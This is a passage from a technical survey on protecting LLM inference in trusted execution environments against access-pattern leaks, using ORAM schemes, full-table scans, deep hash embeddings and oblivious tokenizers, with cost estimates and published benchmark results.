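The observer sees four different slots in a random order. There are 20 × 19 × 18 × 17 = 116,280 such sequences, all equally likely whatever entries the program needs. If the program had needed entry 7 four times, it would have read entry 7 once and then three dummies, and every sequence of slots would still have been equally likely.

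The third lookup would have revealed the repetition if it had gone back to slot 13, which the stash prevented, or if it had made no read at all, which the dummy prevented.

After four lookups the stash is full, and the program reshuffles all 20 blocks under a new key. It sorts the blocks by their new positions with a sorting network, because the observer could follow the copies if the program copied each block directly to its new slot.

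This reshuffle moves a lot of data when rows are large. The 128,256 rows of Llama-3.1-8B's embedding table need a stash of about 358 rows and a reshuffle every 358 lookups. Lee and colleagues use a bitonic sorting network, which works on a power-of-two number of blocks, here 131,072. It makes about 10 million comparisons, each of which reads and writes two rows of 8 kB. If all of this data went through main memory, one reshuffle would move 329 GB and take 1.6 seconds at 200 GB/s. Spread over 358 lookups, that is 0.92 GB per lookup, almost as much as the 1.05 GB of a full scan.

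The guarantee holds for any stash size, so the program can use a larger stash and reshuffle less often. With a stash of 2,816 rows, the most that fit into the same sort, the average falls to about 0.14 GB per lookup, including the stash scan. But one lookup in every 2,816 still has to wait for the reshuffle unless the program can do it in the background.

### One access to Path ORAM

Tree-based schemes avoid the long pause by moving a few blocks at every access. In Path ORAM, the program stores the table in a binary tree. Each node is a bucket with a fixed number of slots, usually four, and dummy blocks fill the empty slots. A position map assigns each entry to a random leaf. The entry may be in any bucket on the path from the root to that leaf, or in the stash.

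For 16 entries, a tree with eight leaves is enough. It has 15 buckets and therefore 60 slots. To look up entry 7, the program takes four steps:

1. It looks up entry 7 in the position map and finds, say, leaf 5. It then draws a new random leaf, say leaf 2, and records it in the map.
2. It reads all four buckets on the path to leaf 5 into the stash.
3. It finds entry 7 in the stash and passes it to the model.
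4. It writes the four buckets back, starting at the leaf. Each bucket receives up to four entries from the stash whose own paths run through it. The program fills any remaining slots with dummies and encrypts every block afresh.

If the leaves are numbered 0 to 7 from left to right, the paths to leaves 5 and 2 share only the root. Entry 7 must therefore go into the root bucket, or stay in the stash if that bucket is full. Later accesses can move it down towards leaf 2.

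The observer sees the program read and rewrite the path to leaf 5. The program chose that leaf at random when it last used entry 7, and had not revealed it until now. The next lookup of entry 7 will follow the path to leaf 2, which was chosen independently of leaf 5. Over M lookups, the observer therefore sees M independent random leaves, and every possible sequence of leaves has probability (1/8)^M.

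The scheme fails if so many blocks are left over that the stash overflows. Stefanov and colleagues proved that, with five slots per bucket, the probability of more than R blocks remaining in the stash after a sequence of accesses is at most 14 × 0.6002^R. For R = 100, this bound is about 10⁻²¹. In their experiments, four slots per bucket were enough, and the stash was usually empty after an access.

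Path ORAM saves nothing on a 16-entry table, because a path has 16 slots. But doubling the table adds only one bucket to each path. Llama-3.1-8B's embedding table needs 17 buckets per path, so each access reads 68 rows and writes 68, a total of 1.1 MB.

| Method | How the cost per lookup grows with n rows | Rows moved per lookup, Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Full-table scan | n | 1.05 GB |
| Square-root ORAM, stash of 358 rows | √n × log² n, mostly for the reshuffle | 0.92 GB on average |
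| Path ORAM | log n for the path | 1.1 MB, plus the work on the stash and position map |

The figures in the last column are calculated and assume that the data come from main memory. The logarithmic growth of Path ORAM holds for blocks of at least about log² n bits. For this table, log² n is about 290, and an embedding row has 65,536 bits. Umar and colleagues count the work as well as the data moved, and give log² n for tree-based ORAM and n for the scan.

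### Hiding the ORAM's own steps

Stefanov and colleagues assume that the observer cannot see the client's memory. But in a TEE, the client is part of the same program as the model, and the operator can observe which addresses it accesses in its stash and position map. Every step of the ORAM software therefore also has to be constant-time.

This means that writing the path back in Path ORAM takes a lot of copying. The software must not reveal which stash blocks it chooses, so it scans the whole stash for each bucket on the path. Umar and colleagues used a stash of 150 blocks. With 17 buckets, the software makes at least 2,550 masked copies of an embedding row, or 21 MB of data, though most of it would come from the cache.

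Circuit ORAM uses the same kind of tree but puts only the wanted block into the stash. To move blocks back into the tree, it first uses their leaf numbers to choose which ones to move, then goes through the stash and the path once, holding only a few blocks at a time. This requires fetching two extra paths per access, but it let Umar and colleagues use a stash of just 10 blocks. Circuit ORAM therefore needed fewer instructions even though it moved more data.

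The position map has the original problem on a smaller scale. It holds one leaf number for each token, so reading only a token's entry would reveal the token. The program could instead scan the whole map and use a mask to update only that token's number. At 4 bytes per leaf number, Llama-3.1-8B's map takes up 0.5 MB, about half the size of the rows in a path access.

A larger position map can be stored in its own ORAM, which has a smaller position map. This can be repeated until the last map is small enough to scan. Umar and colleagues packed 16 leaf numbers into each block and, for Circuit ORAM, used this recursion for tables of more than 4,096 blocks. With those settings, Llama-3.1-8B's map would fill 8,016 blocks, and the map for those blocks would fill 501. One embedding lookup would then require scanning 501 leaf numbers and making three tree accesses in sequence, because each access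 needs the leaf number found in the previous step.

### Whether a cheaper ORAM is possible

Goldreich and Ostrovsky also proved that an ORAM's overhead must grow at least in proportion to log n. Their proof assumes that the scheme only moves blocks around and never stores them in a more elaborate encoding. *Is There an Oblivious RAM Lower Bound?* (Boyle and Naor, 2015) showed that this assumption would be hard to drop for an ORAM that knows all its requests in advance, because doing so would also prove new limits on the size of circuits that sort numbers, which was an unsolved problem.

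Larsen and Nielsen (2018), in *Yes, There is an Oblivious RAM Lower Bound!*, dropped that assumption for ORAMs that receive their requests one at a time, as a model does when it generates text. For n blocks of r bits and a private memory of m bits, they proved that the average overhead is at least proportional to log(nr/m). When the private memory holds at least one block but is much smaller than the table, the bound simplifies to log n.

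The proof considers a sequence of operations whose first half writes random data and whose second half reads the same entries. The second half must fetch a lot of data from memory last accessed in the first half. An observer can count these return visits, so a secure ORAM must make about as many for every other sequence of the same length. The same argument applies within each half, each quarter and so on. Each return visit counts at only one of these levels, and the number of levels grows with log n.

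The bound counts only the data moved between private and observed memory, not computation, so it leaves out most of what makes Path ORAM slow in software. It also doesn't cover servers that compute on the stored data, but ordinary memory chips can't do that. It gives only a rate of growth, so it can't be used to predict how many milliseconds a lookup will take.

Larsen and Nielsen's lower bound does not cover lookups in an embedding table, because its proof relies on writes and the table never changes during inference. In *Is there an Oblivious RAM Lower Bound for Online Reads?*, Weiss and Wichs considered ORAMs that only have to answer reads. Goldreich and Ostrovsky's older bound covers this read-only case, but only for schemes that move whole blocks around. Square-root, Path and Circuit ORAM all move embedding rows as whole blocks, so their overhead must grow at least as fast as log n.

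Weiss and Wichs described a read-only scheme that might do better. It stores the table in an error-correcting code that lets the program recover any row by reading a few positions, and many different sets of positions work for each row. The program keeps several shuffled copies of the encoded table and never reads the same position in a copy twice before reshuffling, so the observer sees only random positions.

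The overhead would grow with log log n. For 128,256 rows, log n is about 17 and log log n is about 4, but the actual overhead also depends on constant factors. The scheme needs better codes and smaller sorting circuits than anyone knows how to build, but nobody has proved them impossible. A general lower bound for reads would have to rule them out, so Weiss and Wichs consider such a proof beyond current methods.

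### Problems in a language model

One scan of the table can look up all the tokens of a prompt, but ORAM lookups are harder to batch. Each access changes the stash and the position map that the next one needs, so Umar and colleagues processed the lookups in a batch one after another. Running them in parallel could also reveal a repeated token, because two threads that looked it up before either had assigned it a new leaf would both read the same path.

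For Llama-3.1-8B, 256 lookups in Path ORAM would move about 285 MB of rows, compared with 1.05 GB for one shared scan. Both would move the same amount at about 940 tokens. The token count at which the scan becomes faster depends on the processor, because the scan's masking work also grows with every token but is easy to divide between cores. On GPT-2 medium, Circuit ORAM was faster than Umar and colleagues' separate scans.

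Tree-based ORAM also takes much more memory. In Umar and colleagues' recommendation models, the dummy blocks and position maps multiplied the size of the tables by 3.3 to 3.4. Their largest model grew from 931 GB to 3.1 TB. At the same ratio, Llama-3.1-8B's embedding table would grow from 1.05 GB to about 3.5 GB, which is manageable on a server.

Models that use the same weights for the embedding table and the last layer would need an ordinary copy of those weights alongside the ORAM, because computing the last layer's output requires knowing which row belongs to which token. The program also writes to the ORAM at every access, so it cannot share a read-only copy of the weights with other programs.

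Path ORAM's security proof assumes randomised encryption, which produces a different ciphertext every time the program writes a block, even if the data are the same. According to Umar and colleagues, current server TEEs such as Intel TDX and AMD SEV instead encrypt memory with AES-XTS, which is deterministic, so the same data at the same address always produce the same ciphertext.

An observer who can read the encrypted memory, for example through physical access to the server, could compare a path before and after the program writes it back. Slots with unchanged contents would keep the same ciphertext. If one slot near the leaf and one in the root changed, the observer could guess that a block had moved between them and try to follow it through later accesses. A co-located program could not do this, because a cache timing attack does not reveal ciphertexts.

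The ORAM software can prevent this by encrypting each whole row with fresh randomness before writing it. Adding a counter to each row would not be enough, because AES-XTS encrypts memory in separate 16-byte pieces and only the piece with the counter would change. For Llama-3.1-8B, the software would have to encrypt 68 rows, or 0.56 MB, every time it wrote a path back.

Square-root ORAM is less exposed, because it leaves the main table unchanged between reshuffles. Lee and colleagues point out that a reshuffle moves blocks to new addresses and that AES-XTS includes the address in the encryption. The observer therefore cannot match the old ciphertexts with the new ones. The reshuffle can still leak information if the observer can see the encrypted memory during the sort. When a pair of slots keeps its ciphertexts after a comparison, the observer can tell that the program did not swap them.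 Enough of these observations would reveal the new order.

### Using known future lookups

*LAORAM* (2021) describes an ORAM for training models with large embedding tables. During training, the program already has the upcoming examples, so it can find out in advance which rows it will need together. LAORAM combines those rows into superblocks and tries to place them on as few paths as possible. One path access can then fetch several useful rows.

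LAORAM also reshapes the tree into a "fat tree", which reduces the number of background evictions, extra accesses that clear blocks out of the stash. In tests, LAORAM was 5 times as fast as Path ORAM on a recommendation data set and 5.4 times as fast on a language data set with XLM-R, a multilingual language model. *LAORAM* claims the same security guarantee as Path ORAM.

Inference offers much less opportunity to plan ahead. In prefill, the program knows every token in the prompt before the first lookup, but it assigned the tokens' rows to leaves before the prompt arrived. To group those rows, it would first have to fetch them from their separate paths, and the model would then already have its embeddings. Grouping could help only if the model needed the same rows together again.

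In decode, the next token is unknown until the model has chosen it, so there is usually only one lookup per user to plan for. The table does not change during inference, so Lee and colleagues keep several shuffled copies of the tokenizer's tables, and one can answer lookups while another is being reshuffled.

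## Measured costs for embedding tables, and embeddings computed without a lookup

A scan and an ORAM both keep the embedding table and hide which row the program needs. Deep hash embedding (DHE) replaces the table with a small neural network that computes each token's embedding from the token's number, so there is no row to hide. Umar and colleagues measured all three methods on the same server. DHE was the fastest for processing a prompt and roughly tied with the best ORAM when generating a reply for one user. Their scan was slow in both phases, mainly because each lookup ran on a single core.

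### Computing an embedding from hashes

Kang, Cheng and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to Embed Categorical Features without Embedding Tables for Recommendation*, proposed DHE to save memory in recommendation models. The program computes an embedding in three steps:

1. It puts the token number x through k hash functions of the form y = ((a × x + b) mod p) mod m, where "mod" means the remainder after division. Each function has its own fixed constants, and m is typically a million.
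2. It scales each result to the range −1 to 1.
3. It passes the k scaled numbers through several fully connected layers, which multiply them by matrices of trained weights. The last layer's output is the embedding.

A toy version with three hash functions, p = 101 and m = 10 gives these results for tokens 7 and 8:

| Hash function | Token 7 | Scaled | Token 8 | Scaled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ((37x + 12) mod 101) mod 10 | 9 | 1.00 | 5 | 0.11 |
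| ((58x + 5) mod 101) mod 10 | 7 | 0.56 | 5 | 0.11 |
| ((23x + 84) mod 101) mod 10 | 3 | −0.33 | 6 | 0.33 |

The two tokens get unrelated inputs by design, because their adjacent numbers do not imply similar meanings. The network also needs many hashes to tell its inputs apart. In one of Kang and colleagues' tests on film ratings, the model ranked a film the user liked above another film 92.7% of the time with two hashes, 97.4% with 32 and 97.7% with 1,024.

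The program reads the same constants and weights in the same order for every token, so its access pattern doesn't depend on the text. The remainders need care, because division can take longer for some numbers than for others. A programmer can avoid this by replacing division by a fixed number with a multiplication and a shift. Umar and colleagues analysed memory accesses and branches, but not the timing of individual instructions. Precomputing every token's hashes would be a mistake, because the program would then have to look them up in a table.

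Many recommendation systems save memory by using a hash to choose a row in a smaller table, but this does not hide which row is read. *Private Data Leakage via Exploiting Access Patterns of Sparse Features* (Hashemi, Xiong and colleagues, 2022) showed that accesses to recommendation tables can identify users or reveal sensitive attributes, and that an attacker can often reverse a hash meant to disguise those accesses.

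When security is not required, DHE is a slow way to get an embedding. Kang and colleagues generated a million embeddings in batches of 100, which took 76.1 seconds with DHE and 3.4 seconds with a table on a CPU. A GPU cut DHE's time to 27.2 seconds but did not speed up the table.

### Results for GPT-2

Umar and colleagues tested GPT-2 medium, a model with 355 million weights, a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens and 1,024 numbers per embedding row. Their DHE network had 2,048 hashes and four layers. They ran the model with 16 threads on an Intel Ice Lake Xeon processor, inside Intel SGX, an older kind of TEE that protects a single program instead of a whole virtual machine. The prompt had 256 tokens. These are the times for one user, with the increases calculated from them:

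| Method | Prefill | Increase | Decode, per token | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary lookup, unprotected | 183.7 ms | – | 37.2 ms | – |
| Full-table scan | 534.7 ms | 191% | 57.1 ms | 53% |
| Path ORAM | 3,355.5 ms | 1,727% | 51.5 ms | 38% |
| Circuit ORAM | 250.8 ms | 37% | 38.6 ms | 3.8% |
| DHE | 190.0 ms | 3.4% | 38.9 ms | 4.6% |

The ranking changes between the phases because the methods differ in how much work they can share or run in parallel. For a single lookup, Path ORAM adds 14.3 ms and the scan adds 19.9 ms, so Path ORAM is faster in decode. In prefill, the 16 threads can scan for 16 tokens at once, but Path ORAM must process all 256 lookups one after another.

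DHE benefits most from a long prompt. It must read its network's weights even for one token, but it can reuse each weight for all 256 tokens in the prompt, so it added 6.3 ms to the whole prompt, compared with 1.7 ms for a single token in decode. Decoding for several users together has the same effect. With 1, 8 and 12 users, DHE added 1.7, 1.9 and 1.3 ms to each step, while Circuit ORAM added 1.4, 4.4 and 9.3 ms.

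For a complete 128-token reply to one user, these times imply an increase of about 4.5% with DHE and 5.0% with Circuit ORAM. Umar and colleagues suggest using DHE for prefill and Circuit ORAM for decode when there is only one user. That would save 0.3 ms per token, or less than 1%, which hardly seems to justify the 514 MB that the ORAM takes up, over a third of the size of the model.

The unprotected model was slow, which makes all the percentages look smaller. Its weights are about 1.4 GB, which the server could read from memory in roughly 7 ms, but each decode step took 37.2 ms. With more efficient software, a 1.7 ms delay would be a larger share of each step, although the same improvements might also speed up DHE.

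### Why the measured scan was so slow

GPT-2 medium's embedding table takes up 206 MB at 4 bytes per number. A scan at 200 GB/s, close to the server's maximum, should take about 1 ms. The measured scan took 19.9 ms, or about 10 GB/s.

The scans were slow because each lookup apparently ran on its own thread, and a single thread cannot read memory at anything like full speed. Separate threads would also explain why the delay hardly changed with the number of users. Scanning added 19.9 ms to a decode step with one user, 21.6 ms with eight and 22.0 ms with twelve. In prefill, each of the 16 threads had 16 tokens to look up, and the scans added 351 ms, or about 22 ms per token on each thread. The single-threaded scans of recommendation tables also ran at about 9 GB/s.

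Together, the 16 threads scanned about 150 GB/s in prefill, though some of that data probably came from the cache. If they had split one token's scan at the same combined speed, it would have added about 1.4 ms to a decode step, the same as Circuit ORAM and slightly less than DHE. The scan was therefore slowest in decode more because of how the program used its threads than because of any limit of the method.

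A better scan would also help in prefill, but probably not enough to beat DHE. If the program looked up all 256 tokens in one shared pass, as a matrix multiplication, the lookup would take about 15% as much arithmetic as the rest of the model. The DHE network has 14.7 million weights, or 4% of the model's total, which is close to the measured increase of 3.4%. By the same reasoning, the shared scan should add around 15%, well below the 37% for Circuit ORAM.

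The ORAM figures also depended heavily on the software. Umar and colleagues started from an existing program, ZeroTrace, and made its Circuit ORAM about five times as fast by moving the whole ORAM into protected memory, fixing bugs and removing function calls. They put less effort into the scan, so the comparison is not entirely even.

### What DHE costs in training and quality

A scan or an ORAM returns exactly the row the model learned in training. DHE cannot do this for an existing model, because its 14.7 million weights would have to reproduce a table of 51.5 million numbers. Umar and colleagues therefore replaced GPT-2's embedding table with DHE and trained the model further on web text. They had to adjust the whole model, not just the new embedding network, to get good results.

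The paper measured quality by perplexity, which indicates how uncertain a model is about the next token. A perplexity of 15 means the model is, on average, as uncertain as if it were choosing between 15 equally likely tokens. After the same kind of further training, DHE reached 15.0 and the original table reached 14.6. The 2.7% difference is small, but the paper did not test whether it affected particular tasks, such as answering questions or writing code.

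The network can also be difficult to train. Kang and colleagues found that their networks tended to underfit rather than overfit. They got better results by normalising the values between layers and replacing ReLU with a smoother activation function.

DHE requires training, which limits who can use it. Someone who downloads a model can add a scan without changing any weights, but needs data and computing power to add DHE. Most current models have also been trained to follow instructions, and more training on ordinary web text could undo part of that, so a developer would probably have to introduce DHE before the instruction training.

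DHE doesn't save memory in GPT-2, because the last layer still uses the embedding table's weights. The DHE network adds 56 MB, or 4%. A developer can convert a trained DHE network into a table by running every token number through it and storing the results. The table gives the same embeddings, so the program can switch between DHE and a protected table without retraining.

### Recommendation models

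Recommendation models give DHE a much greater advantage, since their tables are so large. Umar and colleagues trained models on two public data sets from the advertising company Criteo, known as Kaggle and Terabyte. Each has 26 tables. They used one thread and processed 32 requests at a time:

| Method | Kaggle | Terabyte |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary lookup, unprotected | 1.58 ms | 2.02 ms |
| Full-table scan | 7,970.6 ms | 44,996.4 ms |
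| Path ORAM | 323.1 ms | 761.9 ms |
| Circuit ORAM | 23.9 ms | 39.9 ms |
| DHE, networks of equal size | 29.4 ms | 30.7 ms |
| DHE, smaller networks for smaller tables | 17.4 ms | 20.0 ms |
| Best mix of scan and DHE | 11.9 ms | 17.5 ms |

Even the best method made the Kaggle model 7.5 times as slow, though its response time stayed well within the usual limit for such services. Accuracy on Kaggle was 78.82% with either tables or DHE. The mix also reduced the model's size from 2.1 GB to 25 MB, whereas ORAM increased it to 6.9 GB.

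Scanning the table once for all 32 requests could reduce the time to as little as a 32nd, or about 250 ms for Kaggle. That would still take ten times as long as Circuit ORAM.

On the model based on Meta's data, Circuit ORAM took 1.35 seconds and the best mix took 0.56 seconds. The mix needed 1.2 GB of memory instead of 931 GB. These numbers are less certain because Umar and colleagues could not train this model. They assumed that networks of the size they used for Terabyte would be accurate enough.

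### Choosing between a scan and DHE

A scan takes longer as the number of rows grows, while a DHE network of a given size takes the same time however many rows it replaces. The scan is therefore faster for small tables. With 64 numbers per row, 32 requests and one thread, the two methods were equally fast at about 3,300 rows. When 24 models ran on the server at once, this point rose to about 4,500 rows.

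Larger batches favour DHE, which can use each weight for more requests, while more threads favour the scan because they can share table data in the cache. Umar and colleagues measured the threshold between the two methods for a range of batch sizes and thread counts, which takes a few hours for each server and row width. The program looks up the threshold when it runs. Of the 26 Kaggle tables, 16 were always faster to scan and seven were always faster with DHE. For the other three, the faster method depended on the batch size and thread count.

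To support both methods, they trained the whole model with DHE, then used the trained networks to generate tables for the smaller features, so they did not have to train a separate model for every combination of settings.

The program may choose a method based on the table size, batch size and number of threads, because none of these reveals what a user entered, but it must not base the choice on the value it is looking up. For example, if it scanned a small table for the few hundred common tokens that make up much of ordinary text and used DHE for the rest, an observer could tell the two methods apart and learn whether the token at each position was common or rare. Caching recently computed embeddings would reveal repeated tokens in the same way.

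In a language model, the program can choose how to produce embeddings based on the inference phase and the number of tokens in the batch. This choice reveals the length of the prompt, which Umar and colleagues already treat as public.

### Larger models and GPUs

GPT-2, released in 2019, is tiny by current standards, so its percentages do not carry over directly to newer models. The scan should take a smaller share of inference time in larger models, because the embedding table makes up less of their weights (14.5% in GPT-2 medium, 6.5% in Llama-3.1-8B). Dividing the scan between cores also becomes essential. At 10 GB/s, a single thread would take about 105 ms to scan Llama-3.1-8B's table, longer than the 75 ms that the rest of a decode step needs at full memory speed.

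DHE gets more expensive as embedding rows get wider. Umar and colleagues made both the number of hashes and the width of the layers twice the width d of an embedding row. With four layers, the network has 3 × (2d)² + 2d × d = 14d² weights, so doubling the row width quadruples the network but only doubles the table. For a vocabulary of 128,256 tokens, the same rule gives:

| Numbers per row | Weights in the table | Weights in the DHE network |
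|---|---|---|
| 4,096 | 525 million | 235 million |
| 8,192 | 1.05 billion | 940 million |
| 16,384 | 2.1 billion | 3.8 billion |

At Llama-3.1-8B's width of 4,096, DHE would add about 3% to the work of a decode step, compared with 7% for the scan. That saving of four percentage points is modest for a developer who would otherwise have no reason to retrain the model. The advantage disappears at a width of about 9,200, but larger vocabularies favour DHE. With Gemma 3's vocabulary of 262,144 tokens, a 4,096-wide DHE network would have 22% as many weights as the table. These estimates assume that the sizing rule still gives good embeddings in larger models, which the GPT-2 experiment cannot show.

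On a GPU, a scan and DHE both consist of matrix multiplications, which the hardware does best, but they may not be necessary. Lee and colleagues assume that the operator cannot observe the memory or L2 cache of a protected GPU such as the Nvidia H100. If that is right, an ordinary embedding lookup on the GPU is safe from the operator. If an attacker can observe the GPU's reads, as on the Apple chips where the CPU and GPU share a cache, the lookup has to be replaced with a scan or DHE on the GPU too.

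Tables too large for the GPU could use an ORAM split between the CPU and GPU. *LAORAM*, designed for training, keeps the table in CPU memory and the position map and stash on the GPU. The GPU requests whole paths, so the CPU never handles the index of the wanted row. A language model's embedding table usually fits on the GPU, so this split is more useful for recommendation models.

Newer evidence also suggests that reading everything can add little time when a program has a lot of other work to do. In *TENNOR*, Qu, Ateniese and colleagues (2026) trained networks with up to hundreds of thousands of output neurons on a CPU protected by Intel TDX. Their system does not normally hide which input features are non-zero. To hide them, it could multiply every feature by its weights, zeros included, which is the same calculation as a one-hot embedding lookup. Qu and colleagues found that this would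 add at most 0.07% to the time per batch with 44 threads. The percentage is so low partly because each batch also involves a great deal of training work, so it is weak evidence about the overhead during inference.

*TENNOR* was 13 to 470 times as fast as a version built on Path ORAM. Its advantage over ORAM in general is probably smaller, because Circuit ORAM was more than 13 times as fast as Path ORAM on the Kaggle model.

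Protecting the embedding layer is not enough if the server also tokenizes the text, a step that Umar and colleagues left to the user's device.

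## Hiding table lookups in the tokenizer

The tokenizer runs before the model fetches any embedding rows, so an operator who tracks the tokenizer's table lookups can reconstruct the prompt without observing the model. If the embedding table is in a protected GPU's memory, the tokenizer and detokenizer may be the only targets left.

Moving the tokenizer to the GPU as well is too slow to be practical. When Lee and colleagues tried it, tokenizing took 276 times as long as on the CPU. GPUs are fast when many threads execute the same instructions, but byte-pair encoding (BPE) follows a different sequence of steps for each word.

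The user's device could tokenize the text instead and send the server only token numbers over an encrypted connection, as Umar and colleagues assume. This is the simplest solution where possible, since the tables of common models are public. But a server that filters prompts, adds documents to them or passes text to other programs still has to convert between text and tokens.

### The lookups for one word

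In the earlier example of "BPE", written "_BPE" to include the space before it, the tokenizer first looks for the whole word in the vocabulary. It would find a common word such as "fast" this way, but it does not find "_BPE", so it looks up the four characters and merges them, starting with the pair that has the lowest rank in the merge table.

| Pass | Pieces | New pairs looked up | Pair merged |
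|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | _ B P E | _ + B, B + P, P + E | _ + B (rank 426) |
| 2 | _B P E | _B + P | P + E (rank 1,687) |
| 3 | _B PE | _B + PE | None |

After each merge, the tokenizer also looks up the new piece in the vocabulary. That makes 12 lookups for a four-character word. The last pair, _B + PE, is not in the merge table, and this failed lookup ends the process.

The lookup of _B + P in the second pass shows that the tokenizer merged the space and the B in the first pass. BPE always produces the same result from the same rules, so an observer can replay the merges and get the same tokens.

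A single lookup can also involve several reads. In llama.cpp, a hash function maps the string to a bucket, which holds a chain of entries, and the program follows the chain until it finds a match. In an example from Hornetz and colleagues, a lookup of "Hello" first reads the entry for "PAINT", which is in the same bucket. These extra reads help an observer distinguish tokens that share a cache line, because the other entries in the chain can show which bucket the program searched. A protected lookup has to hide the bucket, the position in the chain and whether the string was in the table.

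Hornetz and colleagues considered using a secret, random hash function, but did not regard this as a complete defence. Like a fixed set of decoys, the layout would stay the same until the program restarted, so an operator could still learn it.

Tokenizers may also cache the results for recent words to avoid repeating the merges. The missing lookups then reveal that a word has occurred before. Lee and colleagues turned the cache off.

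### Why scanning the tables is too slow

The tokenizer's tables are much smaller than the embedding table. Llama-3.1 has 128,000 vocabulary entries and 280,147 merge rules, which together would take up 6.5 MB at 16 bytes each. A full scan of them at 200 GB/s would take 33 microseconds, compared with 5.3 milliseconds for the embedding table.

But the tokenizer makes far more lookups. Lee and colleagues measured about 3.2 per byte of text for Llama-3.1. If a word and its space take six bytes on average, a 2,000-word prompt needs about 38,400 lookups. Scanning the tables for every lookup would take 1.3 seconds in total. On their server, an unprotected Llama-3.1-8B returned its first token for such a prompt in 0.13 seconds.

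The tokens of a prompt can share one pass over the embedding table because they are all available before the lookups begin. In the tokenizer, however, each merge determines which pairs to look up next. Different words could still share a pass, but the program would need a new pass for every round of merging. It would also have to run the same number of rounds for every prompt to avoid revealing how many each one needed. Even then, the 2,000-word prompt would require almost 16 billion comparisons between a key and a table entry.

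### The oblivious map

Hornetz and colleagues tested defending the tokenizer with an oblivious map, a table searched by key and built so that different searches produce indistinguishable access patterns. They stored the whole Llama 3.2 vocabulary in the map, using existing software from the company Oblivious Labs.

Every key in the map has to be the same size to hide the token's length. Llama 3.2's longest token is 128 bytes, so making every key that long wastes a lot of memory. Smaller keys make the map faster but exclude longer tokens. A 32-byte limit excludes 3,976 tokens, but these made up only 0.0018% of the tokens in WikiText-103, a large collection of Wikipedia articles. The share was 0.045% with a 16-byte limit and 10.06% with an 8-byte limit. The tokenizer can still represent the affected text with shorter tokens, but the model then receives a different token sequence than usual.

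Hornetz and colleagues compared the oblivious map with an ordinary hash table on 100,000 tokens from WikiText, using an Intel Core i9-12900K desktop processor. The map was 53 to 369 times as slow, depending on key size. They called the overhead acceptable because a lookup took only microseconds, much less time than the model takes for a short query. Lee and colleagues cite the same figures as evidence that the approach is impractical.

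Both views are reasonable, but for prompts of different lengths. Suppose an oblivious lookup takes 5 microseconds. A 60-byte question needs about 200 lookups, which add a millisecond that nobody would notice. A 2,000-word prompt needs 38,400 lookups, which would take 0.19 seconds, longer than the rest of the work before the first output token. The benchmark understates the problem because it covered only the conversion of finished tokens into numbers and left out the lookups BPE makes to produce them, about 13 per token at four bytes per token.

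Lee and colleagues later built a complete tokenizer on the same design and tested it on a busy server with 4,000-word prompts. The server never completed more than 0.90 requests per second with this tokenizer, compared with 4.45 without the protection. Each access changed the map's internal records, so requests had to wait for each other even when the processor had idle cores.

Hornetz and colleagues suggested, but did not test, adapting private set intersection for long prompts. This is a cryptographic method for finding the items that two lists have in common. Hornetz, Yavarzadeh and colleagues (2026) write on their project page that they notified Intel in November 2025, along with companies that rely on confidential computing for private inference, including Apple, Google, Meta and Microsoft.

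### Shuffled copies that take turns

OTRO, which Lee and colleagues published in June 2026 and have since revised, takes advantage of the tokenizer's tables never changing. It uses square-root ORAM, which must reshuffle its table after a fixed number of lookups. In the June version, the lookups alone made the tokenizer 2.4 times as slow. Waiting for every reshuffle made it 323 times as slow, compared with 13 times for Path ORAM. Square-root ORAM is therefore the better choice if the program can reshuffle without making the tokenizer wait.

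OTRO first combines the vocabulary and merge rules into one table of fixed-size buckets, so that an observer cannot tell the two kinds of lookup apart. To find an entry, the program hashes the key to get a bucket number, then uses a secret permutation to turn that number into a position in the shuffled table. It does both calculations in the processor's registers, so no memory access reveals the intermediate results. It then reads the whole bucket and compares the key with every entry, so a failed lookup reads exactly as much as a successful one.

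To save space, the buckets hold a short fingerprint of each vocabulary string instead of the string itself. Two strings in the same bucket must have different fingerprints, so the program checks for clashes when it builds the table and picks a new hash seed if it finds one. Lee and colleagues found no clashes in 10,000 attempts with different seeds.

The program keeps several copies of the table, each shuffled in a different secret order. One copy answers lookups until it reaches its limit, and then the next takes over while the program reshuffles the first in the background. An operator can see the switch, but its timing depends only on the number of lookups. An ORAM that also stored new data would have to keep its copies consistent, which would make this scheme much harder.

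The copies must be ready again by the time the tokenizer needs them. Suppose there are n copies, each answers s lookups, and the tokenizer makes r lookups per second. After one copy is used up, the others last for (n − 1) × s / r seconds. If T is the time it takes to reshuffle a copy, the tokenizer never has to wait as long as

T ≤ (n − 1) × s / r.

For Llama-3.1-8B, Lee and colleagues used 29 copies, each serving 16,000 lookups. The June version took 3.2 microseconds per lookup. At that speed one copy lasts 51 milliseconds and the other 28 together last 1.4 seconds, so each reshuffle has to finish within 1.4 seconds. About 28 reshuffles may be running at once, and the server needs enough processor cores for all of them. Raising s would mean fewer reshuffles but a larger stash, which the program has to scan at every lookup.

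OTRO also splits long prompts into chunks and tokenizes one while the GPU processes the previous one. It splits them only between words, where BPE never merges, so the model receives exactly the same tokens as before. Suppose tokenizing a chunk takes time a, processing it on the GPU takes time b, and there are m chunks. The time to first token (TTFT) is then roughly

a + (m − 1) × max(a, b) + b.

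If the GPU is slower than the tokenizer, the total time is a + mb, and the user waits for the tokenizer only on the first chunk. If the tokenizer is slower, the total time is ma + b, and the GPU keeps running out of work.

### Results on a protected server

Lee and colleagues tested OTRO in a virtual machine protected by Intel TDX, with an Nvidia H100 GPU. For comparison, they tuned a tree-based ORAM for the tokenizer. With that ORAM, tokenization took 19.3 times as long, and time to first token (TTFT) rose to 3.1 times the unprotected figure on average. TTFT grew much less than tokenization time because unprotected tokenization is only a small part of it, about 7% for Llama-3.1-8B.

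With OTRO, time to first token (TTFT) for 2,000-word prompts was 1.8 to 2.1 times the unprotected figure, an extra delay of roughly 0.1 to 0.2 seconds. On long prompts, three of the four models were as fast as without protection, but Gemma-3-4B's TTFT was still 1.4 to 1.9 times the unprotected figure.

A rough calculation explains most of this. At six bytes per word, 3.2 lookups per byte and 3.2 microseconds per lookup, protected tokenization takes about 61 microseconds per word. The table gives the unprotected TTFT divided by the number of words, which is roughly the GPU time available per word to hide that work.

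| Model | 2,000 words | 32,000 words | 100,000 words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 63 µs | 85 µs | 158 µs |
| Qwen3-8B | 74 µs | 96 µs | 185 µs |
| Gemma-3-12B | 84 µs | 91 µs | 111 µs |
| Gemma-3-4B | 54 µs | 37 µs | 44 µs |

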